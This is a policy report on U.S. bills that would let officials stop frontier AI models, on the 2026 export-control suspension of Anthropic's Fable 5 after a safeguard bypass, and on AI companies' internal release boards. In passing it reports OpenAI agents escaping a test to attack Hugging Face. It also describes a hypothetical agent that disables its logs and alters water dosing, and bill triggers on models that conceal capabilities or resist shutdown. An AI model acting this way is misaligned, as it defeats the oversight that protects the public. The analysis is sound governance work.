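The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets out how a stop would begin and end. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

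The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in share prices doesn't count as damage. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour by the model:

- It gives help with a biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available.
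- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

"Imminent" means that the risk is present or impending. No harm has to have occurred, so the Secretary could act on test results alone.

An order could cover a model's development and internal use as well as its deployment, so it could have applied to the OpenAI agents that broke out of an internal test in July. It could also be limited to certain customers, uses or channels of access. By default, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, which would stop a developer from relaunching the same model under a new name.

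The order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. It probably does not bind a stranger who independently runs a downloaded copy.

Section 8 applies to every developer above 10^26 training operations, whatever its revenue. The department can raise that threshold but not lower it, so the section would not cover a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to fall below it. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside verifier. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must report it to the Secretary within 72 hours. For smaller developers, the Secretary would rely more on the companies' own reports.

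#### How an order would begin and end

The Secretary can begin by issuing a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order is issued. If the danger is too imminent for that, the Secretary can skip both steps but must explain why in writing.

A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must disclose the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The hearing offers limited protection because the Secretary also makes the decision, or appoints the officer who conducts the hearing.

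To keep the model off for longer, the Secretary must issue a final order, with a full written finding, while the provisional order is still in force. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at the time.

A provisional order lapses if officials haven't finished by day 45, and they can't issue another on the same facts. An understaffed department could therefore lose a justified order, or rush out a weak final order to avoid losing it.

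Applying to the Secretary to rescind the order is quicker for the developer than waiting for the hearing. The developer can apply at any time, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the danger has passed. With the invented values from the previous section and an order that prevents 80% of the harm, the break-even probability is about 7% if a mistaken order lasts 14 days, and about 14% if the developer has to wait 30 days for the hearing.

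Except for constitutional claims, courts cannot review a provisional order until a final order has replaced it. The federal district court in Washington then has sole jurisdiction, and it can set the order aside only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse, a developer could lose 45 days of business without a judge examining the order.

Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it could afford to pay and keep the model running. Executives probably wouldn't try, because wilful violation would also carry up to ten years in prison.

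#### The exclusivity clause

Section 8 would also be the only means by which any federal official, including the president, could limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to block it. The sponsors evidently want to stop officials from using other powers for this purpose when they have a dedicated one.

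How well this works depends on the word "ground". If the Commerce Department sent a developer an export-control letter and explained that hackers could use the model to bring down a power grid, the clause would make the letter unenforceable. But if the department said only that foreign nationals must not have access to sensitive technology, the clause doesn't clearly apply, even though the effect on the developer may be identical.

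Officials choose which reasons to write down, and in June they gave very few. The clause covers action taken "in substantial part" because of a catastrophic risk, so a court could consider reasons that officials didn't state. But it would need evidence of those reasons, which a developer may struggle to get in the first days of a shutdown. A stricter clause could have barred any suspension of a frontier model outside section 8, but it would also have blocked federal action on privacy or consumer fraud, such as the order to Everalbum to delete its models.

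The clause binds only federal officials. The bill separately bars states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing or incident reporting. An order to shut down a deployed model isn't obviously any of these, so the bill as introduced might leave California free to stop a model that Commerce had examined and decided to leave running.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

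Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives on the same day that the FRONTIER Act was introduced. Their bill would give the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to stop AI models. The Secretary would act through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence.

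The Secretary would have to determine that a "covered incident" has already occurred outside structured testing. Four kinds qualify:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system behaves in a way its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
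- There is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

Three of the four require no injury or financial loss. The last is very broad. A coding agent that cheats on a test to finish its task is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, which would give the Secretary grounds for an order. The developer's main protection is the proportionality rule. For a small incident, the Secretary might only have the company suspend a single account.

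A company under an order would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users and confirm that it has complied. The department would then check, by audit or inspection if necessary. That would meet one of Perez's objections to the European rules, and the records would help investigators work out what went wrong.

The developer has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to answer. If the Secretary doesn't answer, the request counts as refused. The developer can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The order stays in force throughout, and the bill sets no expiry date for it. Delay therefore favours the government under this bill, whereas it favours the developer under the FRONTIER Act.

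At best, this procedure corrects a mistake within a week. With the same invented values, the break-even probability for a seven-day mistake is about 4%. But if the office is too busy to read the petition, a mistaken order can stand for months.

Defying an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's figure, but only after a hearing by the department. The bill has no prison terms, but the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the order, which would worry a rich company more than the fine.

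The bill covers systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies only if the company running the system offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular model, the bill wouldn't cover a new model until the year after it first earned that much. Claude Fable 5 was three days old when the government moved against it. The department could fix this when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires it to do within 90 days.

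The bill also may not cover the event that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and used a model that OpenAI hadn't released, while the bill excludes incidents in structured testing. Arguably, a test stops being structured once the agents reach the open internet, since the bill describes red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. A developer's lawyers would argue that the test was still structured, and the text of the exclusion would support them.

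### Other American proposals and their prospects

Anthropic has drafted a bill that would require a court order to stop a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the order, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. The trigger is close to the FRONTIER Act's, a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Requiring a court order would give developers more protection from arbitrary orders, but officials would have to prepare a case before they could stop a model. Anthropic might itself receive such orders, so it has an obvious interest in that requirement. Judges can grant urgent requests within hours, so the delay may be tolerable if the evidence is ready.

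Senators have been drafting their own bill. It would let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

A bill to ban artificial superintelligence would pause all development of systems above 10^25 operations until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. During the pause, nobody could train such a system or deploy an unreleased one. The pause would apply without any finding about a particular model, which would avoid arguments over whether a model had met the conditions for a stop, but it would stop harmless projects along with dangerous ones.

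Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticizes Governor Newsom's shutdown proposal for California and the federal proposals for assuming that someone can recognize an imminent catastrophe. It asks what evidence would count and whether anyone has tested the shutdown procedure. The two House bills define their triggers in some detail, but neither requires a company to rehearse a shutdown.

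By early December 2026, none of these proposals had become law. The AI Kill Switch Act was before the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, told reporters that Congress could pass it before the session ended.

Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that at the end of November Trahan had published a summary of the revision but no full text. The details of section 8 could therefore still change.

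Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, and many of them want AI legislation. But a Republican president would still have to sign it, so Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. President Trump's June executive order did not address whether he would accept a power to stop a model.

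### The main designs compared

| Power | Who gives the order | Trigger | Time limit | Penalty for defiance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, article 79 | National authority | Risky system in breach, and the company doesn't correct it in time | None stated | Set by national law |
| EU AI Act, article 93 | European Commission | Necessary and appropriate | None stated | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
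| Korea, 2020 act | Head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | None stated | None in the article |
| Korea, AI act | Science minister | Violation found by investigation | None stated | Administrative fine |
| Vietnam | State agency | Serious incident | "Temporary" | None in the article |
| China, 2026 rules | Several regulators | Refusal to correct, or serious circumstances | None stated | Up to 200,000 yuan for violations |
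| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Secretary of Commerce | Present or impending catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | $10 million a day, prison |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | Covered incident has occurred | None stated | $20 million a day |

Only the FRONTIER Act has a fixed expiry date. Under the others, a stop lasts until an official or a court ends it or the company corrects the problem.

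### One incident under the two House bills

In a hypothetical case, a large American developer sells an AI agent to water companies. Its model is big enough, and earned enough last year, for both bills to apply. On day 0, engineers at one company discover that the agent has switched off the software that recorded its actions, apparently to finish its work faster. Nobody has been hurt. On day 6, investigators find that the same agent tried to change the chemical dosing in another company's supply, which serves 300,000 people, but an employee stopped it. The developer finds the fault and repairs it on day 16.

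| Day | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Subverting a monitor is a covered incident, so Homeland Security can issue an order | Commerce lacks evidence of a catastrophic risk |
| 2 | Last day to ask for reconsideration | No order |
| 6 | Order in force; reconsideration due by day 7 | Commerce can issue a provisional order |
| 16 | Developer can ask informally or go to court | Developer can apply to have the order lifted |
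| 30 | Order continues unless officials or a court end it | Last day for Commerce to answer the application |
| 51 | Same | Provisional order lapses if no final order has replaced it |

The AI Kill Switch Act allows officials to act six days earlier, which could have saved lives if the second water company had been less careful. But the order on day 0 might have been too narrow to help. Officials could have responded proportionately to the disabled log at one company by suspending only that company's account, and the agent would then have kept running at the other.

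After the repair, the FRONTIER Act is better for the developer and its customers. Commerce must lift the order if the fault was the only source of danger, and it has two weeks to decide. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the period for reconsideration ended before anyone knew what the fault was. Homeland Security would probably lift the order once it saw the repair, but the bill doesn't require it to. The developer's only formal recourse is a court case, which it must file by day 60.

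The FRONTIER Act would be the faster of the two against a different danger. Suppose a safety researcher shows that a model will give any user working instructions for making a more contagious virus, and that the instructions aren't available elsewhere. Commerce could issue a provisional order that day. Homeland Security probably couldn't act, because the model did what its user asked, concealed nothing and has not yet caused any deaths.

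## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, a month before members of Congress introduced the two House bills, the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's frontier models out of service. It used export-control law, which regulates what goods and technology American companies may supply to foreigners. This was the first known use of that law against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

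### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In spring 2026 the company held back the first of them, Mythos Preview, for that reason. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos Preview could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people about 20 hours.

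On 9 June Anthropic released the next model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners for defensive security work. The public got Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. The most important safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that appear to seek or give help with an attack. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, so that someone who got slightly past them would probably still not get anything dangerous.

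Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable identified a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic (Fortune, 2026), which made it unlikely to raise a false alarm, though some analysts suspected other motives.

Rozenshtein quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, for the government's version of what happened next. Sacks says officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and Anthropic refused. Semafor's *Anthropic's conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* also reports that the company had dismissed the White House's concerns.

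At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before it could give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

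### Why an order about foreigners shut out everyone

A licence requirement forbids a transaction until the government permits it. Commerce's earlier letters to chip exporters concerned particular buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. A chip company can comply with such a letter by turning away the named buyer, and can still sell to everyone else.

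Anthropic couldn't do the same with a chatbot open to the public. Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have worked, because the letter also covered foreigners living in the United States. Checking passports wouldn't have been enough either, since the export rules exempt foreign citizens who are permanent residents. Many people also reach a model through another company's software, so an American business with one foreign employee could have broken the rule without Anthropic knowing the employee existed.

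The letter applied only to foreigners, but it led to a worldwide suspension that included Americans. It is unclear whether officials intended this. Export-control law governs foreigners' access, so Commerce probably couldn't have directly ordered Anthropic to cut off its American users.

### The dispute over the evidence

Sacks described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up only a few minor, already known flaws. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence and no written details of the security concern.

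Anthropic later tried the same material on other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Amazon and the government also had the report and could repeat the tests. If the result is right, the stop prevented almost none of the harm that Amazon had demonstrated, because an attacker could have used another model, and r in the break-even formula was close to zero for that harm.

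Officials may have worried less about those particular flaws than about what else a bypass could unlock. Only the safeguards keep Fable's users from the full abilities of Mythos 5. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing those safeguards, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of attacks. But Anthropic expects that someone eventually will find one. Its later tests show what Amazon's technique produced, but a skilled attacker might have got more from a variation on it. Given that uncertainty, an export lawyer writing in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* is persuaded by the government's case for stopping the export first and settling the technical merits later.

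The problem with this argument is that it applies to almost any model. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, and it warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That warning is somewhat overstated, because officials could have limited the standard to models whose underlying abilities far exceed what is already available. But they announced no such standard, and Rozenshtein wrote that they reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities.

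The argument is also weaker for Mythos 5 than for Fable. Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design and relied on restricting access to a short list of trusted users. Suspending it took a tool away from people using it to defend computer systems.

In July, a member of a House committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler replied that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call". According to S&P Global (2026), he said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, handles such assessments. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily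 strong".

Anthropic doesn't say whether CAISI reached this view before or after the letter. Still, if the government's own testers thought highly of the original safeguards, officials needed a good reason to treat one bypass as decisive. Perez notes that officials disclosed no specific national-security finding. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and some people suspected that the government was targeting the company again. Officials could have answered that suspicion by publishing their evidence.

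Anthropic agreed in its 12 June statement that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, as its chief executive had said days earlier. But it wanted a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said this order met none of those conditions.

### How the models came back

Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). For two weeks, some of the researchers best placed to fix the safeguards may have been unable to use the models because of the order.

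For Fable, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

The two sides improvised this staged return. The first letter had not explained the concern in detail, so Anthropic had to find out through negotiation what would satisfy the government.

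It is also ordinarily harder to get out of such an order than to impose one. Kessler testified that Commerce can send the letter without formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences. Commerce could therefore stop the models alone, but the other three departments would also have had a say if Anthropic had applied for licences to restart them. Lutnick avoided that review by withdrawing the requirement himself.

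On the day the controls ended, Anthropic also publicly promised to give the government expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and set aside computing power for government testing. Some of this continued earlier work. But the company had negotiated while its best product was off the market and it was preparing to list on the stock market, so it is hard to know how much it would have offered otherwise.

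### The legal basis

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14,409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up the voluntary review of new models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers that take part also work with the government to choose the first outside users. Agencies had 60 days to design these procedures, so no working process existed on 12 June.

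The order declines to authorize compulsory licensing but doesn't ban it. Another section preserves every agency's existing legal powers, and Commerce relied on those. The letter was hard to reconcile with the policy Trump had just announced, but it didn't violate the order.

Officials still needed legal authority. In May, Ball and Frazier had looked for a law that would let a president make developers submit models for vetting. They shortlisted three statutes, which included the Defense Production Act but not export-control law, and thought none of the three was likely to work.

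According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Commerce had cited two grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

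The regulation is a poor basis for such a broad order. Spies in a few countries might well have wanted Fable, and Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' abilities provided a factual basis for that concern. But Commerce required a licence for every foreigner in the world, such as an accountant in Canada, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

Using a hosted model may not even count as an export, since the weights never leave the provider's servers. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

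Commerce's best reply may be that a foreign laboratory could acquire some of the technology through distillation, without seeing the weights. In distillation, someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this.

The Harvard essay compares distillation with reconstructing a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. Such reconstruction is difficult but possible, yet the export rules don't treat giving the runnable version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is good, but weaker if distillation is much easier than reconstructing source code.

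Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that some of a model's answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. This would justify controls on dangerous answers, but to block all answers the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters don't work, which is the fact the two sides disputed. The letter was about the models and didn't mention individual answers.

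The one lawsuit that Mayer Brown and Harvard Law Review describe ended without a ruling on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order. It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the company's law firm. A stop that lasts 19 days can easily end before a judge rules on it, and the government can then use the same legal theory again. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that similar actions could happen again, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

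### GPT-5.6 and the charge of unofficial licensing

On 26 June, the day Lutnick relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies. The government had approved each one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had been showing officials the model for a month and had not expected such tight limits. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it was acting at the government's request and that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

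OpenAI held the model back at officials' request, without being ordered to. Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements dating back to 2024. Because the public didn't yet have the model, the delay was closer to pre-release approval than to an emergency stop. But it was in effect a stop, since most customers couldn't use a finished product for about two weeks.

*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called its own case voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. The difference is smaller if Sacks is right that Anthropic also received a request first, and that the order came after it refused. OpenAI had two weeks to consider that example before it agreed. The food-recall law specifies when an order may follow a refused request, but no equivalent rule set out what would happen if an AI developer declined.

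Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab sees the government's use of existing powers as "a backdoor licensing regime." Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration and co-author of the May article on voluntary vetting, also calls the result an informal licensing system. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, gives the fullest version of the argument. It argues that officials now decide what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The administration reportedly finished its framework for the voluntary review in early August but did not publish it.

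The label is open to doubt because no law requires a developer to apply for permission. Both events also took place within a month, before that framework existed, and OpenAI described its delay as a short-term step. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the review could miss important models if major developers declined to take part. Compulsory licensing would not leave that gap.

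Kessler's testimony is the best evidence for the label. Asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, he answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A review backed by that threat is only formally voluntary, at least for models with strong cyber abilities. If a developer skipped the review, released such a model and faced no consequences, that would be evidence against the label.

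Conner accepts that the government's action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

### What customers did

There is little public evidence of how customers responded to the suspension. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable* reports Legion's claim that every day without Fable disrupted its product and operations, but Legion was suing over the loss and so had reason to stress it.

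Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to find every tool that might call the two models, including tools that automatically adopt the latest version, and to disable or reroute them. It also warned that moving work to another model could require rechecking contracts and data-handling rules. This advice shows what careful companies had to consider, but it doesn't show how many switched models.

The easiest replacement was probably Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic kept online. A customer who moved to it stayed with the same company and subject to the same government, so switching to it wouldn't count as avoidance. Fable had also been public for only three days, too short a time for most businesses to depend on it. Stopping a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would be a much harder test.

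Customers abroad had more reason to look for other providers, since the letter was aimed at them. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said that every company building on American AI faces the same threat of disruption until the rules are clear. Rozenshtein thought a long ban could weaken confidence in the whole American industry. Both comments were predictions, and the ban turned out to be short.

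Anthropic's revenue gives only a rough indication of whether the suspension drove customers away. It reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up 45% in three months, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers disappointing by the company's standards. The quarter began on the day Fable returned, so the figures could show only the loss of customers who stayed away afterwards. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to unpopular models, stronger competition and Fable's data-retention rules, among other things, and doesn't mention the suspension. Those rules require Anthropic to keep Fable customers' data for 30 days to help it detect jailbreaks, so some customers may have left because of one of the company's own safeguards.

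## Safety boards inside AI companies and their power over releases

Commerce officials acted against Fable only after researchers at another company had found a way around its safeguards. A developer's own staff usually see a model's faults earlier, so a safety board inside the company could block its release. But the board gets its information from the managers it oversees, and its members may share the managers' interest in releasing the model.

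OpenAI's system is the best example of how a company can stop its own releases, because two state attorneys general and a lawsuit have made much of it public.

### How a release decision moves through OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company reviews a model before release. Staff test whether the model has reached a dangerous level of ability in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or AI research that speeds up AI development. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which can ask for deeper tests, including by outside experts. If the model has reached a dangerous level, staff also report on its safeguards. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening the safeguards.

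The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision. Management appoints the group's members and can reject their advice. It can also go ahead with a release without hearing from the group, because the framework doesn't allow the group to "filibuster".

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board ranks above management. When OpenAI reorganized it in 2024, the committee and the full board could together delay a release, according to The Decoder. A clearer account of the committee's power dates from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a public mission as well as shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the change in return for undertakings from OpenAI.

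The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lets the committee require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own thresholds would permit the release. Those thresholds, set in the Preparedness Framework, concern harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that could help someone kill 200 people might therefore pass, but the committee could still stop its release. Delaware's version includes the same power, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by AI-safety advocates that tracks whether OpenAI keeps these promises.

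The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, had said that the committee could "request" delays, but the memorandum suggests that management must grant them. Under the memorandum, the committee will also get a contractual "effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. If this works like an ordinary approval right, a release can't go ahead until the committee approves it.

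Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI fits that reading. He said the committee had formally requested delays twice, and that its requests for more data before a final review had held up other models. But OpenAI hasn't published the contract, so outsiders can't tell which decisions need the committee's approval.

Neither the framework nor the memorandum names anyone who can call the committee together in an emergency. Under the framework's fast track, the advisory group is only asked to hurry, while its chair works with management on an immediate response. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework. Kolter can attend the corporation's board meetings and gets the same information as its directors, but this access doesn't help if management hasn't informed the directors.

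Even a safety committee with the power to halt everything can't stop a test it doesn't know about. On 27 June 2026, weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cybersecurity test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. Not For Private Gain, which reconstructs this sequence, found no public information on whether OpenAI's committee knew about any of it.

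Few people learn of the committee's decisions. OpenAI publishes information about major releases, and its employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, but the company doesn't promise to announce when the committee blocks a release. It must warn the California attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, but doesn't have to tell the attorney general when the committee uses that authority. Fortune reported in November 2025 that Kolter had cited confidentiality when asked about any releases the committee had stopped. The public learned of the two formal delays only because he had to testify, and still doesn't know which models they affected or why.

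Management can't formally overrule the committee, but the two are close in practice. Three of the committee's four members also sit on the corporation's board, and by September 2026 nine of the nonprofit's ten directors served on both boards. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a partial remedy that requires the nonprofit to have, within a year, at least two directors, including Kolter, who don't sit on the corporation's board. With weeks left before the deadline, OpenAI had not named the second.

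The undertakings also require the corporation's directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests when making safety and security decisions. Directors who follow this rule should set the standard of evidence for stopping a model much closer to where the public would want it than a profit-seeking developer would. But outsiders can hardly check a director's motives, and according to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten directors have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

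The committee's members are also part-time. Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. There is no public sign that any of them work for the committee. A part-time committee without staff can review a planned launch but is poorly suited to an emergency.

### Release rules and models already in use

Most internal rules concern the decision to release a model. If OpenAI finds evidence that its safeguards are failing, for instance, its Preparedness Framework commits the company only to checking the evidence and reviewing whether the safeguards are sufficient.

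Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to go further. Its October 2024 version promised to withdraw a deployed model if the company couldn't reduce the risk enough by other means. Anthropic had also committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In remarks quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan defended the change by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

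OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must publicly acknowledge the change and remain more protective than the rival. Both companies have a point, because a developer that stops alone may lose customers to a less careful one without making anyone safer. The same problem is a reason to have a regulator, which can hold every developer in its jurisdiction to the same rule.

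Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, its chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided on releases. The company designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to elect directors, eventually a majority of the board. The trust's members are outsiders with no shares in the company. They could replace directors who kept approving dangerous models, but that would take too long to stop a particular release.

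Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, bars the company from making a model that has reached a dangerous capability level generally available until an internal governance body approves the model's written safety case. This gives the reviewers more power than OpenAI's advisory group has, although they too work for the company.

| Arrangement | Who decides on a release | If the reviewers don't respond | Model already in use |
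|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Chief executive or a delegate | Release can go ahead | Review of the safeguards |
| OpenAI, 2025 undertakings | Board committee can halt it | Probably waits | No explicit rule |
| Anthropic, 2024 policy | Chief executive and scaling officer | Waits | Withdrawal as a last resort |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | Internal governance body | Waits | Updates to the safety case and safeguards |

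Breaking some of these promises can bring legal penalties. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European law. California can fine developers up to $1 million each time they fail to follow their own frameworks. But OpenAI's document mainly covers released models, and it omits the Preparedness Framework's rule about halting the development of models with "Critical" capabilities.

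Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework watered-down, while OpenAI says the two frameworks apply together. Both descriptions can be accurate, but the stricter promise appears to be the one California can't enforce. For incidents after release, the newer framework mentions response teams that contain the problem but doesn't specify who could withdraw the model.

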